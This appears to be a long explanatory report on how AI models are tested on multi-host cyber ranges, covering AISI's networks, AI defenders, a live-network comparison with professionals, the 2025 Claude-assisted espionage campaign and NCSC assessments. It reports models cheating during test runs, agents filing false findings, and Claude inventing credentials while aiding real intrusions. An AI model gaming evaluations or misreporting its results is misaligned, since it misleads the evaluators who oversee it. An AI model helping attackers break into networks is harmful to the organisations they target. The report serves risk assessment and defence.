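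Rule-breaking is different because the model had a fair chance to solve the task. Leaving out runs in which the model cheated can also reward cheating. Suppose another model captures the flag properly in two runs, fails without cheating in two and cheats in six. It scores 50 percent if the tester leaves out the six runs with cheating, but 20 percent if the tester counts them as failures.

Counting invalid runs as failures can understate the model's ability, since it might have found a proper route if the shortcut had been closed. For a decision about risk, the tester should close the shortcut and run the task again. Until then, publishing a range is safer. In the two-host example, the score would be 20 percent if all three invalid runs were counted as failures and 50 percent if they were counted as successes.

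A model that breaks a rule late in a run can keep the checkpoints it had already earned if the evidence for them is sound. If an alert ends a run, the tester should find out whether the alert was justified. If it was, the run counts as a failure. If it was a false alarm, the tester should do a replacement run.

The tester should write these rules before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose the rules that give the score they prefer. The report should give the number of invalid runs for each model, the reasons they were invalid, and the score with and without them. Milner and colleagues left out 47 attempts that they couldn't evaluate. Counting those as failures would have lowered the overall recovery rate only from 76 to 74 percent, a much smaller change than checking how models got their flags made.

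## Results on the UK AI Security Institute's test networks

The most fully reported series of multi-host results comes from AISI's ranges. Between April and December 2026, the institute published scores on three of them: The Last Ones (an ordinary company network), Cooling Tower (an industrial site) and Zero Energy (a hardened company network). No model had finished any of AISI's ranges before April, but in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra finished the hardest of the three in every run.

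### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 hosts in four subnets. AISI gives the model access to the network but no login. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move laterally and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI marks milestones from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and plots how far each model gets for a given number of tokens.

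AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven that failed. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

In that comparison, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at the full token limit, while GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had five. None of those last four finished, but a model that finishes one run in five would fail five in a row about a third of the time. The four models' average number of steps is therefore better evidence that they were weaker.

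GPT-5.5 has three published scores on this range. OpenAI reported 1 of 10 in the model's system card, dated 23 April. AISI reported 2 of 10 in its post on the model, according to The Decoder, and 3 of 10 in May, without explaining the change. The institute may have tested different versions. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* labels the model in AISI's May chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, although AISI calls it GPT-5.5 in the text. That could explain the third score but not the difference between the first two.

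Chance could also explain the differences if the scores come from separate sets of runs. Adding the scores to get 6 of 30 might count some runs more than once.

The table shows the main results at 100 million tokens per attempt. The figure of 22 steps for GPT-5.5 is read from AISI's first chart of that model, and the last two rows come from a joint US and UK assessment.

| Model | Reported | Attempts finished | Average steps out of 32 |
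|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May | 1, 2 or 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models | July | – | 28.5 |

The range still separated the best models when AISI's single challenges no longer could. Six of those challenges would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI noted in May that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Neither model could reliably finish The Last Ones, even with 40 times as many tokens, so their near-perfect scores on long single tasks were a poor guide to how often they could get through a whole network.

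### Open-weight models on the same range

Open-weight models are further behind on The Last Ones, but the gap is a matter of months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is about as old as Opus 4.5 and was not among the strongest models at cyber tasks even when it was new.

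The gap was smaller on AISI's single challenges, at four to five months. One explanation is that open-weight models have most of the individual skills but can't sustain a long attack. AISI warns that the step counts can't confirm this, since a model that stalls may be unable either to perform the next step or to follow a long plan. AISI also considers its comparison on ranges weaker evidence than the one on single challenges, because it has far fewer ranges. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks its setup slightly underestimates their abilities.

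At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a model that stalls early on average may never finish a network with this many steps.

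Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts when given initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens. UK AISI and CAISI published this result in a joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models, which the testers ran with system-level safeguards disabled, averaged 28.5.

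Kimi K3 got much further in the run it finished than it typically did in the others. If that run contributed 32 of the 170 steps, the other nine averaged about 15. Its overall average of 17 steps is close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so on this measure Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind. This is consistent with the gap AISI had found for the other open-weight models. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts at the same limit, but a single success is too little to show that Kimi K3 was better.

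The agencies also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the browser-attack test. It scored 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the leading US models and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the US models did so in 20 on average. A model can evidently get through a deliberately vulnerable network without being able to write the most difficult attacks. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

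The assessment also suggests that The Last Ones had little room left to measure improvement beyond the strongest models, since an average of 28.5 steps leaves only 3.5 steps missing per run. If the failed runs stopped around step 18, as Mythos Preview's had in April, about three quarters of the runs must have finished. If they stopped later, more of them could have failed, but by small margins.

### Cooling Tower

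Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, but models took longer to solve it than The Last Ones, which has 32. A range with more steps is therefore not necessarily harder.

In its first test, GPT-5.5 failed the range in the same way as the April version of Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 got stuck in the office computers and did not reach the control equipment.

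A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completion by any model. It can therefore complete the industrial part at least some of the time, but its reliability there is unclear because AISI doesn't say where the other seven attempts ended. The model succeeded in between 30% and 100% of the attempts that reached the control system, depending on how many of those seven got that far. A tester who cares mainly about industrial equipment could measure this reliability by starting some runs beyond the office network.

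The same version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. This result and the earlier failures suggest that Cooling Tower is harder, but ten attempts on each range are too few to establish this.

### Zero Energy

By April, AISI expected that tests on networks without defences would soon stop showing differences between the best models. It then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether a model can find and exploit an attack path on its own in a network where the designers planted none.

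The range represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate Windows account systems for the company's offices, its administrators and its research department. The designers required administrators to use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and installed software that looks for malicious activity on individual hosts. SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

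The model started on a separate machine with a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. To prove it had that control, it had to recover the flag, which was the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI told the model its goal but gave no hints about how to reach it.

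| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, so AISI had good reason to leave it out. The other 11 runs all succeeded, so the median times and costs don't mask a set of long, expensive failures. If the twelfth had succeeded too, the results would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent.

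GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leads with this time, but the median run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the model's five hours with AISI's five months. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months is how long the network took to build, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

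GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones, so its success didn't depend on a much larger token budget, at least in the typical run. Its price per token was higher, at about $2.30 per million tokens (median cost divided by median tokens), compared with $0.85 for the Claude Opus models on The Last Ones. Differences in cost between the two ranges would therefore partly reflect what the developers charge.

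The models' methods surprised AISI more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones weren't good enough. Zorz reports that the work drew on cryptography and the internal workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The difference may come partly from the network, since a planted route gives a model less reason to do such research. But GPT-5.6 Sol found no way to the goal on the same network.

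The Astra runs showed that a route existed and that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to find it. AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

### The conditions behind the Zero Energy result

The test's most important flaw was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first taking over the outward-facing hosts. The models had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started as an intruder who already had a foothold. The result therefore shows that the Astra models could get from that internal position to control of the research department, but not that they could have broken into the network from outside.

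This brings the test closer to The Last Ones, where the model also has network access and no login. It also doesn't explain the difference between the three OpenAI models if the same error was present for all of them. AISI plans to separate the two questions in the next version of the range by using one starting point outside the network and another at an existing foothold. Thesis9 adds that the models had no internet access, so they could not look up help during the runs.

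AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and says the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The scores support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models' capability as "Critical".

The network had automatic defences, but no person or AI system watched for alerts and responded to them. The runs show that the installed software didn't stop the attack by itself. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team plenty of time to react if it had noticed anything, but AISI didn't test whether a team would have noticed.

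AISI had to turn off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login secrets, because they didn't work well on the simulated computers. This may have made at least part of the attack easier, since the goal was to obtain a login secret. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The attacks might not work on a fully updated network, which matters if the result is treated as a test of good defence.

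The effect of the network's size is harder to judge. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, runs entirely on the company's own machines and has no real users or forgotten old systems. An attacker therefore has fewer ways in than at a typical company, but also much less to search through. Most organisations now rely on cloud services, but this network has none, so the result provides little evidence about attacks on them.

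Most of these conditions made the task easier, but others may have kept the scores below what the models could achieve. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results, and calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". Every completed Astra run succeeded, so Astra could improve only by finishing in shorter or cheaper runs.

### Comparing results across the series

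The Last Ones shows progress most clearly because its network and token limit stayed the same. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 for a model released in February to 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the leading US models in July. The last figure combines several models, and AISI may have changed its scaffold between tests. Still, the rise is large, and it doesn't depend on whether a few runs happened to reach the final step.

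Zero Energy also allows a fair comparison between OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and its successors always did. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra only in time and cost, which fell by factors of about 2.8 and 2.6. Faster responses from OpenAI's servers could explain some of the time saved, but not the lower cost.

The rise from 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones to 12 in 12 on Zero Energy can't be turned into a rate of improvement. Zero Energy has different defences, a different goal and no planted route, and AISI says it can't put a precise number on how much harder it is. The results do show that by November at least two models could solve a network that AISI had designed to be considerably more secure than the one that the best model usually failed to solve in April.

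AISI estimates the rate of progress from its single challenges rather than its test networks, because it has many more of them. In February it estimated that the length of task models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of 8 months the previous November. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or a faster trend. The Zero Energy result makes a single jump less likely, although it comes from a different kind of test.

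Even AISI, which knew the network best, misjudged how soon a model would solve it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. The misconfigured router may explain part of the error, since it made the range easier than planned.

The series can't be used to rank the developers either, because AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It plans to test other companies' models. If it also ran Mythos Preview on Zero Energy and GPT-6.2 Astra on The Last Ones, readers could compare each model's results on the two networks. The Mythos Preview test would be more useful, since GPT-6.2 Astra would probably finish The Last Ones nearly every time.

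## What a success or failure says about real intrusions

Completing a range is direct evidence that a model can chain the steps of an attack, from reconnaissance to the flag, without a person choosing each one. It doesn't establish that the model could do the same to an organisation that defends itself, or that attackers will use it to cause serious harm, though readers often draw both conclusions. A high score does make both more plausible, since a model that can't get through a simulated network probably can't get through a real one by itself.

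A model's ability to successfully attack a defended organisation depends mostly on things the range left out, especially people who notice an intruder and respond. Researchers could measure much of this with a better test. Whether attackers will cause harm also depends on who can get the model, what they want, whether an easier method would work as well, and how quickly victims recover. No range includes these other factors, so evidence about them has to come from real attacks.

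### Why a pass may overstate the danger

On most ranges nobody responds to the intruder, so a model loses little or nothing by being noisy. For a rough estimate of how much a defender could matter, suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and a defender has a chance q of noticing the intruder and shutting it out at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − q)^32, which is 72 percent when q is 1 percent but only 19 percent when q is 5 percent. With q at 5 percent, a model that finishes 6 of 10 undefended runs would finish about 12 percent of defended ones (0.6 × 0.19). Real steps aren't independent, because a defender who has seen one alert looks harder for the next.

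There is some evidence that models are easy to detect. They repeatedly set off the decoy services in AgentCyberRange, and Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 lacked operational security, the care an intruder takes not to be noticed or traced. GPT-5.5 might therefore have done much worse against an alert security team than its range scores suggest. The judgement dates from April 2026, though, and a model that is easy to detect when there is no penalty for it might be more careful if it were told to stay hidden or scored on doing so.

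Noise also matters less to some attackers than to others. An intruder who wants one ministry's files may lose the chance after a single alarm. A criminal who wants a ransom can move on to another company, which may not know about the failed attempt. At a 12 percent success rate per target, attacks on 50 similar companies would succeed about six times.

The tester also tells the model what to look for, whereas a real intruder often has to work out which data is valuable and where it is kept. Even full success may mean less than it seems. Zorz lists the narrow goal of Zero Energy, recovering one administrator's stored password, among the test's limitations. Still, administrative control is a common step towards stealing a company's data or locking its computers for ransom, so a model that reaches it has done much of an attacker's work, though it would still have to keep that control and use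 it.

Many ranges start the model with a foothold inside the network. Gaining one in a real company's network can be the hardest part of an attack, but intruders can also steal or buy a working login, and AI tools now obtain some footholds themselves. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent automated attacks on British organisations left some attackers with a foothold from which agents or people could continue. A test that starts inside the network is therefore a reasonable model of the later part of an attack.

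Bigger networks also have more ways in, which weakens the objection that test networks are small. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked ten professionals to test a university network of about 8,000 hosts. All ten found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access.

Models have also broken into real systems by accident. Besides the Hugging Face incident, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases show that some of the skills carry over to real targets, but not how often, because the targets weren't chosen to represent ordinary companies.

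### Adding defenders that respond

The most direct way to learn whether a model could beat a defender is to test it against one. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) gives an attacking AI agent an entry point and a set of goals, then runs it first on an undefended network and again on the same network with another AI agent defending it.

The defenders use three arrangements:

- one agent on a single host that sits on an important route through the network
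- a separate agent on every host, each protecting only its own machine
- one agent with root access to every host, which can apply the same protections everywhere

The agents close weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. The team measured success by captured flags on two networks from MHBench, the public set that Singer and colleagues also used. It counted the hosts on which the attacker gained full control on two private networks from the company CYBER RANGES.

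| Network | Without a defender | With Claude Opus 4.6 defending |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 hosts | 100% of flags | 0%, with the best arrangement |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | 100% of flags | 0%, with the best arrangement |
| Military intelligence exercise | all 16 hosts | no hosts |
| Company network | 11 of 13 hosts | 45% fewer hosts |

The upper end of the study's headline range for attacker success, "0–55%", seems to come from the company network, where a 45 percent reduction from 11 hosts leaves 6, or 55 percent. The attack also took three times as long.

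The headline omits a worse result, from a test with a smaller model called alias2-mini as the defender. It matched Opus 4.6 on the MHBench networks and in the intelligence exercise, and on the company network it detected the attacker ten times faster. But because it didn't change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the systems it was defending, the attacker still took 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

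The small model captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench, yet it defended those networks as well as a much stronger model, so defending them was probably fairly easy. A defender with root access can close known weaknesses, and Opus 4.6 finished its first round of this in 4 to 15 minutes. The drop to zero may therefore show mainly that a well-maintained network is harder to attack than a neglected one. The MHBench attackers also had only 60 minutes, while a real intruder can wait for weeks.

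The team argues that a range with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because both sides get better together. That would solve a problem for testers, but it assumes that attackers and defenders can make equal use of a better model. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, disputed this in September, concluding that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Chismon argued that an attacker gets a clear signal when something works and loses little when it doesn't, while a defender has no such signal and acts on systems that people depend on, so a mistaken fix can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.

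The small model's lockout illustrates this danger, but the study measures success only by flags and hosts, so a defender could score perfectly and still leave a company unable to work. Anyone who commissions such a test should ask for a second score that shows whether ordinary users could still do their jobs. The results also call for some caution because three members of the team work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the private networks, including those where the attacker did best without a defender. Across the eight MHBench networks that the team tried, the undefended attacker captured only 41 percent of the flags, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that static ranges no longer offer much resistance.

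### Agents and professionals on a real network

Lin and colleagues tested agents on a network that people were using, with no planted weaknesses. They compared the ten professionals with several existing agents and ARTEMIS, a scaffold they built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among as many helper models as needed, and another component tries to reproduce each reported flaw before the system submits it.

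The network belonged to a university's computer science department. It had mostly Unix machines on 12 subnets, five of which were reachable only through the university's private connection. The university scanned for flaws every month and required stronger monitoring on its more sensitive systems. Every participant got a student's account and started from the same kind of computer. The professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

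The rules forbade destructive actions and anything outside the agreed scope. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network for problems. No agent went out of scope. These precautions were necessary on a live network, but they meant the test didn't measure stealth, because the people watching were there to keep it safe and had no reason to drive the agents out.

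Participants earned points for each flaw they found:

points for a flaw = technical complexity + severity weight

The severity weight ran from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw. If the participant exploited the flaw, its technical complexity was the difficulty of detecting it plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant only confirmed that the flaw existed, its technical complexity was the difficulty of detecting it minus a fifth of the difficulty of exploiting it. For example, a high-severity flaw (weight 5) with a difficulty of 4 to detect and 5 to exploit would earn 14 points if exploited (5 + 9) and 8 if only confirmed (5 + 3).

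The table shows the four highest-ranked participants and the other agents that submitted findings.

| Overall rank | Participant | Reports | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
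| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

One version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because that version would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. The version that used only GPT-5 came seventh, but each version was run only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was luck. The top professional had the advantage of having done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start.

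The formula gives more weight to skill than to danger, though a real attacker would readily use a simple critical flaw. Professional 4 had the highest severity score but came fourth because the flaws they found were simple.

False reports were the agents' clearest weakness. The two versions of ARTEMIS made 22 reports, 7 of them false, while the ten professionals together made 71, 2 of them false. A capture-the-flag test tends to hide this problem, because the scorer rejects a wrong flag and the model can try again. An intruder who wrongly believes that a password works or that a host is under control has to discover the mistake alone, and may raise an alarm while doing so. The agents also had trouble with programs that need a graphical display, but they were better than people at searching systematically and following several leads at once.

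ARTEMIS shows that models can find and exploit flaws on real networks, not just artificial ones. It is weaker evidence about complete intrusions, because participants collected separate flaws and had no final target to reach by moving from host to host. A participant could therefore do well without chaining many steps. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The Incalmo scaffold greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4's results on simulated networks, but with GPT-5 on the university network, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid sequence of tasks. The comparison isn't exact, since the model and the goal were different, but it suggests that a scaffold can suit a family of test networks so well that its scores there are weak evidence of how it would perform on real ones.

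Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, gives less detailed evidence from the British government. In Project DROMOS, the government used advanced AI systems to search its live systems for weaknesses and found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. Readers can't compare this result with ARTEMIS without knowing how many of the issues were false, but it fits the finding that real networks contain many weaknesses a model could exploit.

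### Why a failure may understate the danger

The ARTEMIS results also show that a weak scaffold can hide what a model can do. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6 percent of the single challenges in Cybench and the simpler CyAgent scaffold solved 45.9 percent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. But on the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Someone who compared the scaffolds only on Cybench would have seen no reason to prefer ARTEMIS, and would have missed most of what GPT-5 could do on a real network.

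Part of the difference was persistence. CyAgent declared itself finished in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS kept going by summarising its progress and starting new sessions. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, scored nothing because they refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran on the same models without a refusal.

An attacker would also need a good scaffold, and building one takes skill. This is an obstacle when the best scaffolds are private, but less of one now that Lin and colleagues have released ARTEMIS to help defenders and other agents built for security testing are free to download.

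Tight budgets have a similar effect, since a well-funded attacker can keep paying for tokens. The budget matters less if the model stopped making progress long before reaching it.

Ranges usually test the model alone, whereas a real attacker can step in when it gets stuck. With that help, a model that fails at only one or two points on a long route could complete it. If only an expert could get the model past those points, the model makes experts faster but doesn't turn a beginner into a capable intruder. Zorz reports that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A test with people of different skill levels could show whether beginners would succeed too, but it would be expensive.

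Attackers can also retry, so a model that fails all ten runs of a test might still be useful to someone who can make a hundred attempts. Retrying against a real target usually has a downside, though, because each attempt may lead the defenders to change a password or fix the flaw, which can make later attempts harder. Retries are therefore most useful against organisations that don't monitor their systems for attacks.

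### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which an AI carried out attacks with human help. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

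According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation or to decide which data to take. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary, freely available security tools.

The campaign is strong evidence that a capable group found a model useful for real intrusions, but weaker evidence that the model could have run them alone. The model's share of the work doesn't show how much of the difficulty it handled, because the human decisions may have taken only minutes and still have kept the attack from going wrong.

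Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, the same kind of error that ARTEMIS made later. Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because people had to check the results.

Some security specialists were sceptical of the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he found it hard to believe attackers could get so much cooperation from models that refused or misled everyone else. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Newer models have since completed whole ranges without human direction, which weakens Tentler's objection. Beaumont's objection to calling the attack novel still holds for that campaign, but an attacker who can use old methods on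 30 organisations with little labour may be more dangerous anyway.

Anthropic had records of what Claude did that no outsider had, but it also sells the model and had reasons to present the case as a milestone. Readers can accept the general outline while treating "80 to 90 percent" as the company's estimate, made without a standard way of counting.

### What has happened since

Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the Commission found the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026 and called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign". The Commission didn't name the tool, but Politico reported that EU investigators had identified it as ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework released in July. ARTEX uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws, and is unrelated to ARTEMIS.

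The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission caused some of this disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution. According to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026), most of them were working again by 19 November, and the Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

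This case is better evidence of harm than any result from a cyber range, since a large institution lost the use of some systems. But it is poor evidence of autonomy, because the Commission has not said how much of the work people did, how far the attackers moved through the network or what they wanted. "AI-generated" could mean that an agent ran the whole campaign or that a person used one to find a way in.

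According to Martin, the FBI warned in November that both criminals and state-backed groups were using ARTEX, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That leaves defenders little time to act on an alert, but the figure describes only some of the intrusions and may well come from the fastest ones.

Until recently, sceptics could point out that attacks had not visibly surged. On 22 September, Martin noted that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but there was no sign of a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Experts still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws when the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November.

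That observation no longer holds for attacks that use AI. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving AI hacking frameworks. Both November statements can be true, because a growing share of attacks could involve AI while the total stays about the same. The agency may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. It published no count, so the size of the rise and its effect on total harm are unclear.

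### How the NCSC reads the evidence

The NCSC takes the threat very seriously. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, it judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

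The agency's description of the autumn attacks supports this. The AI agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. They worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that this might change if future frameworks were built with more attention to stealth. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC had similarly judged that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without security updates.

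After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes its main judgements. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. It also warned readers not to take the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection helps only if someone acts on the warning.

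The range results suggest a model that can get through a fairly well-protected network with nobody watching could probably also get through a badly protected, unmonitored one, and many real organisations have such networks. Judgements about hardened and monitored organisations have to be more cautious, because no published test has set the strongest models against a competent human security team.

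The agency's statements differ on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Chismon thinks attackers will benefit more, at least in the short term. The annual review says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can define what normal behaviour looks like. The two views are compatible if defenders take time to use their advantage, and the review says that the advantage "is not a given". *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* offers some support for both views, since its best defenders stopped the attacker completely and its worst one made no difference.

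The NCSC's forecasts go further than its observations. Martin reports that the agency considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and that it expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. The agency has access to secret intelligence, so its forecasts deserve some weight, but outsiders can't check its reasoning.

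The autumn attacks also affect which range results are most relevant to current risk. According to the NCSC, attackers mostly combine hacking frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Such models' results on networks with known flaws are probably a better guide to current attacks than the strongest models' results on the hardest range. The strongest models' results are more useful as an early warning, because the NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027, and nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

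## How results are used in release decisions

The developer weighs a model's score on a test network with other evidence and gives the model a risk level. That level determines which safeguards the model needs, and the company's leaders decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The score alone, whether high or low, doesn't decide whether the model is released. OpenAI has explained its ratings for several models in a row, so readers can see how much its test-network results counted.

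### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, sets two levels for cyber ability. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating the search for useful weaknesses and their exploitation. Critical is the highest level. According to OpenAI, a model reaches it by doing either of two things without human help:

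- finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, important real systems, and turning them into working attacks
- planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

Multi-host tests mainly measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack, but even a perfect score on most ranges wouldn't qualify a model as Critical. These ranges usually have planted weaknesses and few defences, so the targets aren't hardened and the model doesn't need a new strategy. Failure is more informative, so ordinary ranges are most useful for showing that a model is below Critical, which they can do only while some models still fail.

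Neither definition includes a number. OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened".

### Why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 stayed below Critical

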